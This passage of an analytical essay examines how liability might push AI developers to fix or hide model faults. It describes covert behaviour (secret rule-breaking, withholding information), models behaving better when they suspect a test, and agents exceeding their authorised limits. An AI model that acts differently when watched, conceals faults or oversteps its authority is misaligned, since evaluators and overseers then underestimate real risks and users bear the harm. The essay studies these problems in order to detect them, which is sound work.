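In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to reduce covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. They taught two OpenAI models written principles against it and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. Covert behaviour fell about thirtyfold across a wide range of tests, including situations unlike those used in training. This gives some reason to hope that one precaution can reduce many faults.

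The trained models also mentioned more often that someone might be testing them. When the researchers altered the models' written reasoning, making the models more aware of a test reduced covert behaviour, and making them less aware increased it. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from this awareness. A few serious failures remained.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model behaves covertly in 12 per cent of cases before training, whether or not it suspects a test. After training, it does so in 2 per cent of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.4 per cent, an apparent thirtyfold improvement. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real use, the rate there falls to 1.8 per cent, less than a sevenfold improvement.

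The developer in this example has still made the model much safer, but it has also unintentionally made the remaining fault harder to find. Both a court's expert and a regulator's auditor would underestimate that fault. Liability could therefore lead to some concealment even if everyone at the developer acted honestly, because training against known failures may teach the model to detect when it is being observed.

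### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a hidden fault can stop a release before anyone sues. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had reportedly not stayed reliably within its authorised limits.

All three versions, including the mildest, assume that developers have little reason besides liability to fix a hidden fault. OpenAI's actions weaken that assumption, because it looked for the fault, found it and gave up revenue, at least for a time. It had been less cautious with GPT-4o in April 2025.

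It is unclear why OpenAI behaved differently. An agent that exceeds its authority is more dangerous than a chatbot that flatters people, and business customers would probably notice the problem themselves. OpenAI also made the decision about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a visible failure may have prompted the search for hidden ones. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed too. The case supports relying on internal testing to find severe faults that a developer is already worried about, but gives little reason to rely on it for mild faults that users enjoy.

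### How to tell the three versions apart

The question about shared causes is the easier one to settle. Researchers could copy an openly available model that is too agreeable, then add a filter against advice to stop medication to one copy, train another to avoid such advice, and train a third to be less agreeable in general. They could then measure how each copy responded to subjects other than medication, such as family quarrels and hopeless businesses. If training against the medication advice also reduced flattery on those subjects, a suit over a seizure would probably do more good than the two-failure example suggests.

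That experiment would not show which fix a developer would choose. To find that out, researchers would have to follow developers through a change in liability, such as the first large verdict in the chatbot cases. They would choose their tests beforehand, keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them, and run them on every major release. Some tests would cover failures likely to reach a lawyer, and others failures that users seldom notice. The three versions, and the possibility that developers fix shared causes, predict different results.

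| What developers do | Traceable failures | Hidden failures | Internal tests and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect hidden failures (under-deterrence) | Fall | Fall much less, or not at all | Little change |
| Move effort away from hidden failures (diversion) | Fall | Become more common than the earlier trend implied | Fewer tests for hidden failures |
| Make failures harder to trace (concealment) | May not fall | May not fall | Fewer written findings and shorter retention |
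| Fix shared causes | Fall | Fall by a similar proportion | Little change |

The tests would be affordable, because researchers would need only about 12,000 conversations with each version to reliably detect a fall in the rate of flattery from 9 to 8 per cent. Finding a comparison group would be harder, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models and all of them would hear about the verdict on the same day. Developers that sell only to businesses might be a better comparison group because they have less to fear from injured consumers, though they would differ in other ways too.

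Outsiders also cannot easily count tests that a company never runs or findings that it never writes down. A court order requiring OpenAI to hand over its pre-launch safety evaluations might help them detect such changes, because it would resemble the Capital One ruling. Former employees and auditors could say whether developers wrote less afterwards, and anyone could compare the next system cards with earlier ones. If the documents became less detailed while the models' measured behaviour stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of concealment.
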